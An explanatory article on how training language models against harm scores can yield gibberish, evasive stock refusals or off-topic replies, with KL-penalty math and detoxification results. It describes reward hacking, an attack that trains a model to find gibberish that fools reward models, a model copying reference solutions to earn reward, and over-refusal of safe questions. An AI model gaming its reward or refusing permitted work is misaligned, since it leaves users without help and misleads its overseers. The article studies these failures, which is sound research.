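# Harmless but nonsensical: how optimising against harm can degrade a language model's replies

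## What is a harmless but nonsensical reply?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of existing writing, some of it dangerous or abusive, and then train or adjust it further so that it does not reproduce that material. This second step can succeed by the developers' own measure but replace harmful text with replies that are useless to the people using the model, such as blank space, garbled words, endless repetition, remarks on some other subject, or a stock excuse. Most of these are literally nonsense. The stock excuse is good English, but it belongs to the same subject because it also leaves the user no better off and similar training can produce it.

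Suppose someone asks a model, "Which cleaning products must I never mix?" The question is sensitive because a full answer names ways to make toxic gas at home. It also has a clear answer, which the Washington State Department of Health publishes in *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, considers nearly the same question by imagining 1,000 people sending it. Most of them are curious or worried about safety, the facts are easy to find, and the few with bad intentions gain little from the answer, so Anthropic concludes that answering is probably fine.

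Here are five invented replies, each with two invented harm scores. The first score is a yes-or-no verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and the second is a graded estimate between 0 and 1.

| Reply | What it contains | Verdict | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | Quantities and steps for filling a room with toxic gas | 1 | 0.97 |
| Safe answer | "Never mix bleach with ammonia, which some glass cleaners contain, because that makes toxic chloramine gases. Keep it away from acids too, such as vinegar and toilet bowl cleaner: they release chlorine gas." | 0 | 0.08 |
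| Stock refusal | "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I can't help with that." | 0 | 0.01 |
| Off-topic text | "Let the butter soften before you beat it with the sugar." | 0 | 0.00 |
| Garbled text | "the the mixer of of }} vlor seven seven" | 0 | 0.00 |

The yes-or-no verdict catches the harmful answer and leaves the other four tied. The graded score separates those four but wrongly ranks the one useful reply below the refusal, the baking tip and the gibberish. The numbers are made up, but a scorer that reacts to words like "toxic" could plausibly produce this pattern. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls chat models from 2023 that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) because they gave too much weight to the word "kill".

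A harm score is meant to separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and researchers judge it on that, so none of this is a defect in the score. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for testing such scores, gives a metric credit for placing harmful replies above harmless ones, including replies that the benchmark classes as merely useless. A metric can do well on this benchmark while giving every harmless reply the same score. Problems arise when people also use the score to rank the harmless replies.

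Researchers often record little besides harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful text. Sixty-six of the papers reported how often the attacks succeeded. Seven reported perplexity, a rough check on text quality discussed below, and one reported a rate of helpful replies. This imbalance is understandable because red teamers are looking for harm, but it leaves few records of what the harmless replies were like.

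### How a model's replies change under training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. To make a kind of reply rarer, a developer has to change these probabilities.

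Developers usually shape a model's replies by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of material. In the simplest version, they supply example replies for the model to imitate, and each training step raises the probability of the tokens in those replies.

Other methods use a score instead of an example. A classifier is a model that sorts text into classes, such as toxic and not toxic, often with a probability attached. A reward model outputs a single number for how good a reply to a given prompt is. In the standard procedure that Lambert describes, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred reply higher. Only the difference between the two scores is meaningful. A difference of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply.

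Reinforcement learning then uses the scorer to train the model. The model generates replies, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable and those of low-scoring replies less so. Over many rounds, the model's output moves towards whatever scores well. The scores are the only guidance, as there is no written description of a good reply. Lambert warns that reinforcement learning is a strong enough optimiser to extract all the reward the scorer will give, including reward for text nobody wanted.

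Developers commonly discourage the model from changing too much by subtracting a KL penalty from its score. They keep a copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model, and measure how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The measure, KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), is how much more probable the new model makes its own replies than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those replies. It is zero when the two models have identical probabilities, and large when the new model favours text that the reference model would almost never have produced, such as most gibberish. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a weight that the developers choose.

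Perplexity also rests on token probabilities, but it describes a text and not a change in a model. It expresses how surprising the text is to some language model, per token. For a text of $N$ tokens to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, each conditional on the tokens before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

If a model assigns the three tokens in "open the window" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The inverse is 64, and its cube root gives a perplexity of 4. This means the model's average uncertainty at each step was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Three random tokens with a probability of 1/1000 each would have a perplexity of 1000. The $N$th root makes it possible to compare a sentence with a page, because long texts always have tiny total probabilities.

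A text with low perplexity is predictable, but not necessarily good. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* calculates the perplexity of the text "red red red red blue" in a language of three colour words. For a model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3, the perplexity is 3. For a model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, it is 1.89. The second figure is lower because that model gives red a higher probability, but the text is equally dull in both cases.

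### The suppression objective and what it leaves open

A suppression objective is a training or selection target that penalises an unwanted behaviour without specifying what should replace it. Minimising a toxicity classifier's output is a suppression objective, but imitating careful answers to dangerous questions is not, because those answers supply the replacement. The proxy score is the number the method actually optimises, which in the first example is the classifier's output. The intended goal is what the developers wanted that number to represent, which for a chat model is a reply that is both harmless and useful.

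*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which would be harmless and completely useless. This assistant would satisfy an objective that only suppresses harm about as well as anything could, as would one that always printed a blank line.

Replies that meet the target but miss the goal take a few forms, and it helps to sort them by fluency and coherence. A reply is fluent if it reads as well-formed language, whatever it is about, and coherent if it makes sense as a whole and is relevant to the prompt.

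Degenerate output carries no usable meaning. It can be blank, garbled, stuck in a loop, or word salad, which is grammatical but makes no sense. Published definitions differ in their details. Under the grading instructions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), an answer is degenerate if it is empty, breaks off before the end or falls into a repetition loop. The instructions in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) test for gibberish, which includes stray symbols, languages mixed until the meaning is lost, and answers that start coherently but drift into nonsense. One of their examples is "Purple Monday calculates the refusal of seventeen." They classify a correct answer surrounded by nonsense as gibberish, but not a wrong answer in clear prose.

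Irrelevant but fluent text is harder to detect. The baking tip in the table is complete, not repetitive and free of stray symbols, so it could well pass both of those checks, and a reader can tell it is irrelevant only by comparing it with the question.

An evasive reply is also fluent, but it avoids the question with stock wording. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports both repetition and evasion. Typical outputs near the end of one training run were "member member" and "contributor contributor", while replies from a small chat model included openings such as "As a neutral AI language model, I don't have personal experiences". A reply can also be both evasive and repetitive. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that trained a model to answer "No idea" about chosen topics so that it would no longer show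 its knowledge of them. Of 4,000 replies to questions on neighbouring topics, which the model should still have answered, 3.4% were refusal-style answers and another 0.8% were refusal words repeated over and over.

Counting refusals helps identify evasive replies, but not the other kinds of harmless but nonsensical reply. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the share of unsafe replies and a refusal rate, which separates replies that are safe because the model refused from those that are safe because it complied harmlessly. The paper detects refusals by matching set patterns of wording. Gibberish is not unsafe and would normally match none of these patterns, so on those two figures alone it would pass for a harmless answer. It also reports measures of usefulness, which would be needed to tell the two apart.

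### Failures that look similar

Hallucination is made-up or unsupported information. A reply stating that vinegar is safe to add to bleach would be fluent, relevant and false. It would be worse than the garbled reply because someone might act on it, but it is not degenerate, because its meaning is clear. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, distinguishes such failures by having a judge model score fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness separately, each from 0 to 10.

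For relevance, that rubric gives top marks to a reply that refuses and connects the refusal to the question, while a relevant reply that does not refuse gets 2 or 3. This makes sense for a model that is supposed to have lost the knowledge in question. Applied to the question about cleaning products, however, it would mark the safe answer below a refusal unrelated to the question. Whether a refusal is a failure depends on what the developers wanted for that prompt, so it can't be determined from the wording alone.

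Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant about giving detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home than about saying which products are dangerous together. Declining the first request is a warranted refusal, while declining the second is over-refusal, the refusal of something the model could have answered safely. Evasion is separate from both because it concerns how the reply deals with the question. A stock formula in answer to the request for instructions would be a warranted refusal, but still evasive. Bai and colleagues wanted their assistant to engage with unethical requests and explain why it was turning them down, so they counted evasiveness as a fault even where refusing was correct. Anthropic also holds that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe, since it withholds information and leaves legitimate work undone.

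Training can also make a model worse at everything. Developers can check for this by giving the model prompts that nobody wanted to suppress, such as a question about how long to boil an egg. If those replies are garbled too, the training has damaged the model in general and not only its handling of dangerous subjects. This can happen even without a harm penalty. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to follow street directions given as compass points and then tested it on "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step on these new directions fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. The developers had penalised no particular behaviour, but the fine-tuning had overwritten an ability the model already had.

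### Whether to call it reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Specification gaming is a closely related term, but reward hacking is more common in work on language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to using a single score to represent many qualities, which gives quite different behaviours the same number. The four harmless replies in the table, which all score zero, are a small example.

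Published work does not support calling every bad reply described here reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists overly cautious replies among its examples of hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* labels hacking and degenerate output separately, and uses the degenerate label to check whether the model has lost ability. Wang and colleagues add that in large models the failure rarely looks like total collapse and more often like a model that looks good under evaluation, which would include gibberish only if the evaluation failed to detect it.

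The label therefore needs an argument in each case, based on how the reply scored in training. Training may have favoured a nonsensical reply because it scored better than the reply the model would otherwise have given. The same may be true of an evasive reply. But nonsense may also have received no reward at all, and appear only because the training method broke the model. A nonsensical reply can be the same string of tokens in either case.

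## Why can nonsense win when only harm is penalised?

In the cleaning-products example, gibberish had a slightly lower graded harm score than the useful answer. If training only minimised that score, even this small gap would be enough for gibberish to replace the useful answer. A KL penalty counteracts this by penalising gibberish. Whether nonsense wins depends on the balance between the harm score and the penalty, and a short formula gives the exact result for the best model that such training could reach.

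### The best model under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt and let $y$ stand for a possible reply. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives this reply, $\pi(y)$ for the probability under the model in training, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Here the reward is the harm score with a minus sign, so a reply with harm 0.95 has a reward of −0.95. Training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

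The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ is the weight that the developers put on it. The model that maximises the whole expression is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each reply by its sum over all replies gives probabilities that add up to 1.

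*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't increase the total, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same for every reply. That derivative is $r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)$. Setting it to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the formula.

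So the best model is the reference model with each probability multiplied by a factor that depends on harm. When $\beta$ is large, all the factors are close to 1 and the probabilities change little. Tiny differences in harm produce enormous ratios between the factors when $\beta$ is small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers two replies that are equally likely under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta=0.001$, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the reply with the higher reward becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

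### Four replies as the penalty weakens

Suppose the reference model has only four replies to the question about cleaning products, with these invented numbers:

- a harmful answer: probability 0.60, harm 0.95
- a useful and safe answer: probability 0.25, harm 0.10
- a stock refusal: probability 0.1499, harm 0.03
- gibberish: probability 0.0001, harm 0.00

The formula then gives the following probabilities. The divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

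| $\beta$ | Harmful | Useful | Refusal | Gibberish | Average harm | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 25% | 14.99% | 0.01% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.4% | 37.5% | 24.1% | 0.02% | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 45.3% | 54.7% | 0.05% | 0.062 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | about 0 | 0.15% | 98.5% | 1.3% | 0.030 | 1.9 |
| 0.003 | about 0 | about 0 | 6.4% | 93.6% | 0.002 | 8.5 |

At $\beta=0.1$, only about one reply in 4,500 is the harmful answer, and nearly half the replies are still useful. In the rows below that, probability moves from one harmless reply to another, which improves the score by only a few hundredths of a point. These last gains also require the most divergence, which rises from 1.9 to 8.5 nats as the model moves from the refusal to the gibberish.

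The last row follows from comparing the total penalties for two models. A model that always refused would have a harm penalty of 0.03, plus $\beta$ times 1.9, the logarithm of 1/0.1499. A model that always printed gibberish would have no harm penalty, but would have a penalty of $\beta$ times 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000. At $\beta=0.01$ the totals are 0.049 for refusing and 0.092 for gibberish, so refusing has the lower total. At $\beta=0.003$ they are 0.036 and 0.028, so gibberish has the lower total.

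The same formula gives the exact point at which two replies change places. If reply A is more common in the reference model and reply B has the lower harm score, they tie when

$$\beta=\frac{\text{harm}(A)-\text{harm}(B)}{\ln\pi_0(A)-\ln\pi_0(B)}.$$

The refusal overtakes the useful answer at $\beta\approx0.14$, and gibberish overtakes the refusal at $\beta\approx0.004$. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a toy problem with two high-reward regions, where it predicted a switch at $\beta=0.132$. The optimised model changed its preference between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

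These thresholds can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the score. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* used a toxicity classifier's logit as the reward in a small experiment. A logit is the classifier's raw output before conversion to a probability, and is roughly the logarithm of the odds. It stretches the differences between replies that are all nearly certain to be harmless. Suppose the gibberish in the example has a harm probability of 0.001 instead of 0. It then differs from the refusal by 0.029 on the probability scale, but by 3.4 on the log-odds scale. With log-odds as the reward, gibberish overtakes the refusal at $\beta\approx0.47$, a value that looked quite conservative in the table. Readers therefore need the scale of the reward as well as the KL weight to judge how strong the anchor was.

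### When all the safe replies score the same

If the useful answer, the refusal and the gibberish all have the same harm score, say 0.05, they get the same factor $\exp(-0.05/\beta)$, which cancels when comparing any two of them. As $\beta$ falls, the harmful answer disappears and the others share its probability in their original proportions, leaving 62.5% useful answers, 37.5% refusals and 0.025% gibberish, or one garbled reply in 4,000. Lowering $\beta$ further does not change these percentages. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, equally rewarded replies keep their reference proportions at every strength of the penalty.

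At this optimum, a suppression objective doesn't produce nonsense simply by leaving open what replaces harmful replies. If it scores all safe replies equally, their relative probabilities come from the reference model, and a reference model trained on ordinary writing produces very little gibberish. Nonsense therefore needs a further cause. The scorer may rate nonsense slightly safer than sense, and the anchor may be too weak to outweigh that small advantage, or missing altogether. Or the training updates may not lead to this optimum.

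### Scorers that misjudge nonsense

A harm classifier isn't meant to penalise gibberish, but one might hope that a general reward model would, as hardly anyone prefers garbled text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two leading reward models do.

Their method trains one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a reply, and a fixed rule swaps each token for a different one, which turns readable text into garble. Without this swap, the model would mostly explore readable text. One variant of the rule shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other decodes one model family's token numbers with another family's vocabulary. The reward model scores the garbled version, and reinforcement learning uses that score to update the attacking model. The researchers used no KL penalty, and the attacking model received only the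 score from its target.

The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight replies to each. The main target was a Llama-based reward model that had come first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models pick the better reply. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.48 and the shuffled gibberish an average of 43.78. All 800 gibberish samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The version with the mismatched vocabulary averaged 33.64 and scored higher than GPT-5's answer 97.6% of the time. Against a second reward model, built on Qwen, the corresponding rates were 92.9% and 97.9%. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning reply consisted of programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated among scraps of several languages.

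Most gibberish scores badly, however. Random tokens averaged −3.42 on the first model and never beat GPT-5. The shuffled text from the untrained attacker scored even lower, at −18.15, and won about 1% of the time. High scores come from particular patterns that only a search finds, and they can depend on odd details. With the mismatched vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of a reply scored about 7, well below GPT-5, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. Lambert's lecture slides on gaming reward models list a similar example, the repetition of rare tokens that happen to hit artefacts of the reward model's training.

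The formula lets us estimate how much protection an anchor would offer here. The shuffled gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Suppose the reference model found a gibberish string less likely than a good answer by a factor of $e^{1000}$, which over 2,048 tokens is only a factor of about 1.6 per token. The two would tie at $\beta\approx0.026$, and any larger weight would favour the good answer. The experiment shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and can be found using scores alone. It doesn't show that an ordinary training run, with readable text and a reasonable anchor, would produce it. The experiment also targeted general reward models, not harm classifiers.

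The earlier evidence on harm classifiers is thinner. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) built a search method that changed a prompt and its completion one token at a time, looking for harmless prompts that led a model to toxic text. They first considered using a neural toxicity classifier as the target, but the search kept finding text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were looking for. They replaced it with a cruder measure that adds up a separate toxicity value for each token. Some results still read unnaturally, so they added a term that rewarded predictable prompts, which is a kind of anchor. Because the search selected completions that scored as toxic, its errors on completions were the reverse of those that would help gibberish pass as safe. The study is still relevant because an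 optimiser found the gaps in a toxicity classifier quickly enough to make it unusable as a target.

Some scorers make the opposite mistake and rate nonsense as harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) examined models that had been fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions with one character, and that then answered questions about dangerous subjects the same way. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, judged many of those single characters unsafe, and its average harm rate rose with the perplexity of the replies. Training a model against that classifier would discourage this particular kind of nonsense. Harm scorers therefore don't always favour gibberish, and developers have to test the one they plan to optimise.

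### Over-optimisation and the limits of the anchor

Harm scores are proxies, and optimising a proxy usually improves the intended goal for a while and then makes it worse. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. In over-optimisation, the score can keep rising even on new prompts while the replies get worse, because the measure itself is flawed.

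Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

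They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, involves no further training: the model writes $n$ replies and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the proxy and the method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

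Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, and beyond twice that distance the replies are worse than with no optimisation. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Best-of-$n$ can select nonsense without any change to the model. Suppose the program draws samples from the same four invented replies and keeps the one with the lowest harm score. With 10 samples, it picks the stock refusal about 80% of the time. With 8,192 samples, there is a 56% chance that at least one is gibberish, in which case the program picks the gibberish. With 60,000 samples, that chance is 99.8%. Developers rarely draw that many samples for one prompt, but reinforcement learning generates far more over a training run.

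Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If a proxy equals the true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimisation goes into the noise, but the true quality keeps rising. A fall requires a worse kind of error, such as a proxy that overrates replies more and more as the model moves into unfamiliar text. The kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found fits that description, although Gao and colleagues measured only scores and did not report that their models ended up producing nonsense.

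Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend the law to include the amount of data used to train the proxy. They prove in a simplified model that, with $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, so the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ limits the gain. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow only about as fast as $\log M$, because going further risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on data explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gain, though a plain logarithm fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Under this law, more data adds little to the gain, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by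 only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested both best-of-$n$ and the tilted formula from the start of this section on 8,192 stored replies per prompt. The reference model generated all of these replies, so the experiment tested only selection. The researchers leave training a model this way to future work.

A more accurate scorer doesn't necessarily help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two stories, with another large model as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered straight away led to better peak performance in seven of eight matched comparisons.

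One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge improved from 60% to 83% accuracy through its own training. The writer trained with it peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a writer trained with the original 60% judge stood at 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, as with the reward model that topped RewardBench 2, accuracy on ordinary text was weak evidence of accuracy on text that an optimiser had searched for.

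The evidence that a KL penalty prevents any of this is less clear than the four-reply example suggests. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it, though they warn that this might depend on their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 against a judge that did not reason, and the models exploited the judge in much the same way at every weight. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) had more success by changing the reward model. Without a penalty, training against an ordinary reward model produced poor replies and a large divergence. The penalty was no longer necessary after the reward model was trained further to give unfamiliar replies low scores.

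These results are consistent with the formula. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, and gibberish is far from it, so a strong enough penalty excludes gibberish. Long-winded or flattering replies that a judge overrates are much closer to the reference model, so a penalty that stops gibberish can easily still allow them.

### Updates that do not follow the optimum

The formula describes where training would end if it reached the maximum. Real training proceeds in steps based on samples, and may stop far short of the maximum or optimise something else.

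Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the steps that reinforcement learning takes when it maximises the average reward. Write $p_i$ for the current probability of reply $i$ and $a_i$ for its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. They show that for any two replies,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

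A reply's rate of change depends on its probability, so a common reply gains faster than a rare one with the same score. If the safe replies among the four all have a harm score of 0.05, $p_i a_i$ starts at 0.135 for the useful answer, 0.081 for the refusal and 0.00005 for the gibberish. The useful answer pulls ahead although its score is no better. If the refusal had started out more common than the useful answer, it would have pulled ahead instead, and a model could drift into refusing everything even though refusals score no better than useful answers.

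Rare gibberish gains almost nothing from this rule, which is probably one reason it doesn't take over more often. Training also works from samples, so a reply that is never sampled isn't directly reinforced. But such replies can develop gradually. The attacking model in the study by Zhang and colleagues started with terrible scores and improved step by step, because some garbled replies always scored a little better than others.

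The way some common methods scale scores can also favour nonsense. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, generates several replies to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven replies out of eight are refusals with harm 0.03 and one is gibberish with harm 0. After the division, the gibberish has an advantage of about 2.6. It would have the same advantage if the other seven were dangerous instructions with harm 0.95, because the division removes the size of the gap. A gap of 0.03, which should hardly matter, therefore reinforces the gibberish just as strongly. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write code for graphics processors, reports a related effect. When a small model couldn't solve a task, its only rewarded attempts were likely to be cheats such as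 copying the reference solution, and the same normalisation reinforced them disproportionately.

The direction of the KL penalty also matters. The usual version averages over the new model's replies, so it heavily penalises text that the reference model would not write. The opposite version, forward KL, averages over the reference model's replies. It penalises the new model for making those replies much less likely, but does little to penalise what the new model adds. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some implementations of GRPO may have used an estimate of forward KL by accident, and they derive its optimum, which can even include text that the reference model would never produce. For the four replies with their original harm scores, their formula gives gibberish 19% of the probability at $\beta=0.1$ and 92% at $\beta=0.01$. With the usual penalty, the figures were 0.05% and 1.3%.

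## What happened when models were tuned to lower a toxicity score?

Researchers were lowering the toxicity scores of language models before chat assistants became common, and several groups asked people to read the resulting text. Their results test the argument that nonsense should stay rare as long as something keeps the model close to ordinary writing. Most of the early models continued an unfinished piece of text rather than answering questions.

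### The usual test

The standard benchmark is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. It contains 100,000 openings from English web text, some toxic and some not. The model writes 25 continuations of each opening, each 20 tokens long. These are scored by Perspective API, a commercial classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments. It defines toxic language as language rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic. A score of 0.9 rather than 0.6 therefore means that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, not necessarily that the text is nastier.

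Researchers report two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. Both depend on each prompt's worst continuation, so a model can do badly even if it rarely produces toxic text. For example, if each continuation had a 2% chance of scoring above 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 25 did would be about 40%. Neither figure measures whether the continuations make sense, so a developer who simply minimised one of them would be pursuing a suppression objective.

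### Filtering and guided decoding

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, carried out the early study on which much later work builds. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- **Data filtering.** They removed documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
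- **Output filtering.** The model wrote up to four continuations. The program returned the first one that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- **Guided decoding**, using a method called PPLM (plug and play language models). A small classifier predicts toxicity from the model's internal activations. Before each token, the program adjusts those activations to lower the prediction, while keeping the KL divergence from the original model small.

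They also had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version. The raters judged whether each continuation added toxicity to the prompt, and whether it was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt in topic and style. The quality ratings in the table are averages, and 1 is the best possible.

| Version | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, other prompts | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
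|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Guided decoding | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Toxicity scores fell substantially, but quality ratings hardly changed. The largest change was a four-point improvement in consistency with guided decoding. The largest fall was three points, also in consistency, when the researchers combined the strictest data filter with the output filter.

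The ratings for guided decoding, however, don't show how often the method repeated itself excessively. PPLM occasionally writes degenerate text, and the researchers discarded continuations with too much repetition before the raters saw them. They describe this screening only for PPLM, so it doesn't affect the ratings of the two filters.

None of the three methods was likely to produce gibberish. Text that a model rarely generates will seldom appear among only four continuations, so choosing among them will seldom select it. Data filtering doesn't reward the model for low scores, because the model still learns by imitating human writing. PPLM includes a KL term that penalises moving far from the original model's predictions.

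### When the remaining high scores are mistakes

The human raters agreed that the modified versions were less toxic, so the improvement was real. But a growing share of the remaining high scores were mistakes. After the strongest interventions, the raters judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. One text that scored 0.95 advertised a ten-week course on the double bass and bassoon. The rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores fell from 0.49 for the unmodified model to 0.17 with both filters, but was 0.49 again with guided decoding added. This last combination left only three samples in the highest score band, so its results in that band mean little.

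This can happen even if the classifier is as accurate as before. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 500 out of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 400 of them and 95 harmless texts, so 19% of the texts it flags are harmless. If a filter cuts the number of toxic texts to 50, the classifier flags 40 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so 71% of the texts it flags are harmless. Lowering the score further then mostly means removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions in the score would make their models any less toxic to a human reader.

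### What the filters removed

Data filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, as measured by language-modelling loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity). With the strictest filter, the loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the size. The loss rose by 7% on the documents that Perspective API rated least toxic and by 34% on those it rated most toxic. Some of the increase may come from training on less than a quarter of the documents, though the researchers saw no sign of overfitting.

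Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from distant context, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, well below the smaller model's 41.9%. The good human ratings may not reflect this decline, because raters saw at most 100 tokens at a time and a model that is worse at using distant context might still write passable short texts.

The loss rose more for some groups than for others. The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. It had been best at sentences about Hispanic Americans, but filtering worsened its predictions for these more than for the other three ethnic groups. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. Average loss can stay low even when a filter removes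 nearly everything on some topic, so the real gaps could be larger.

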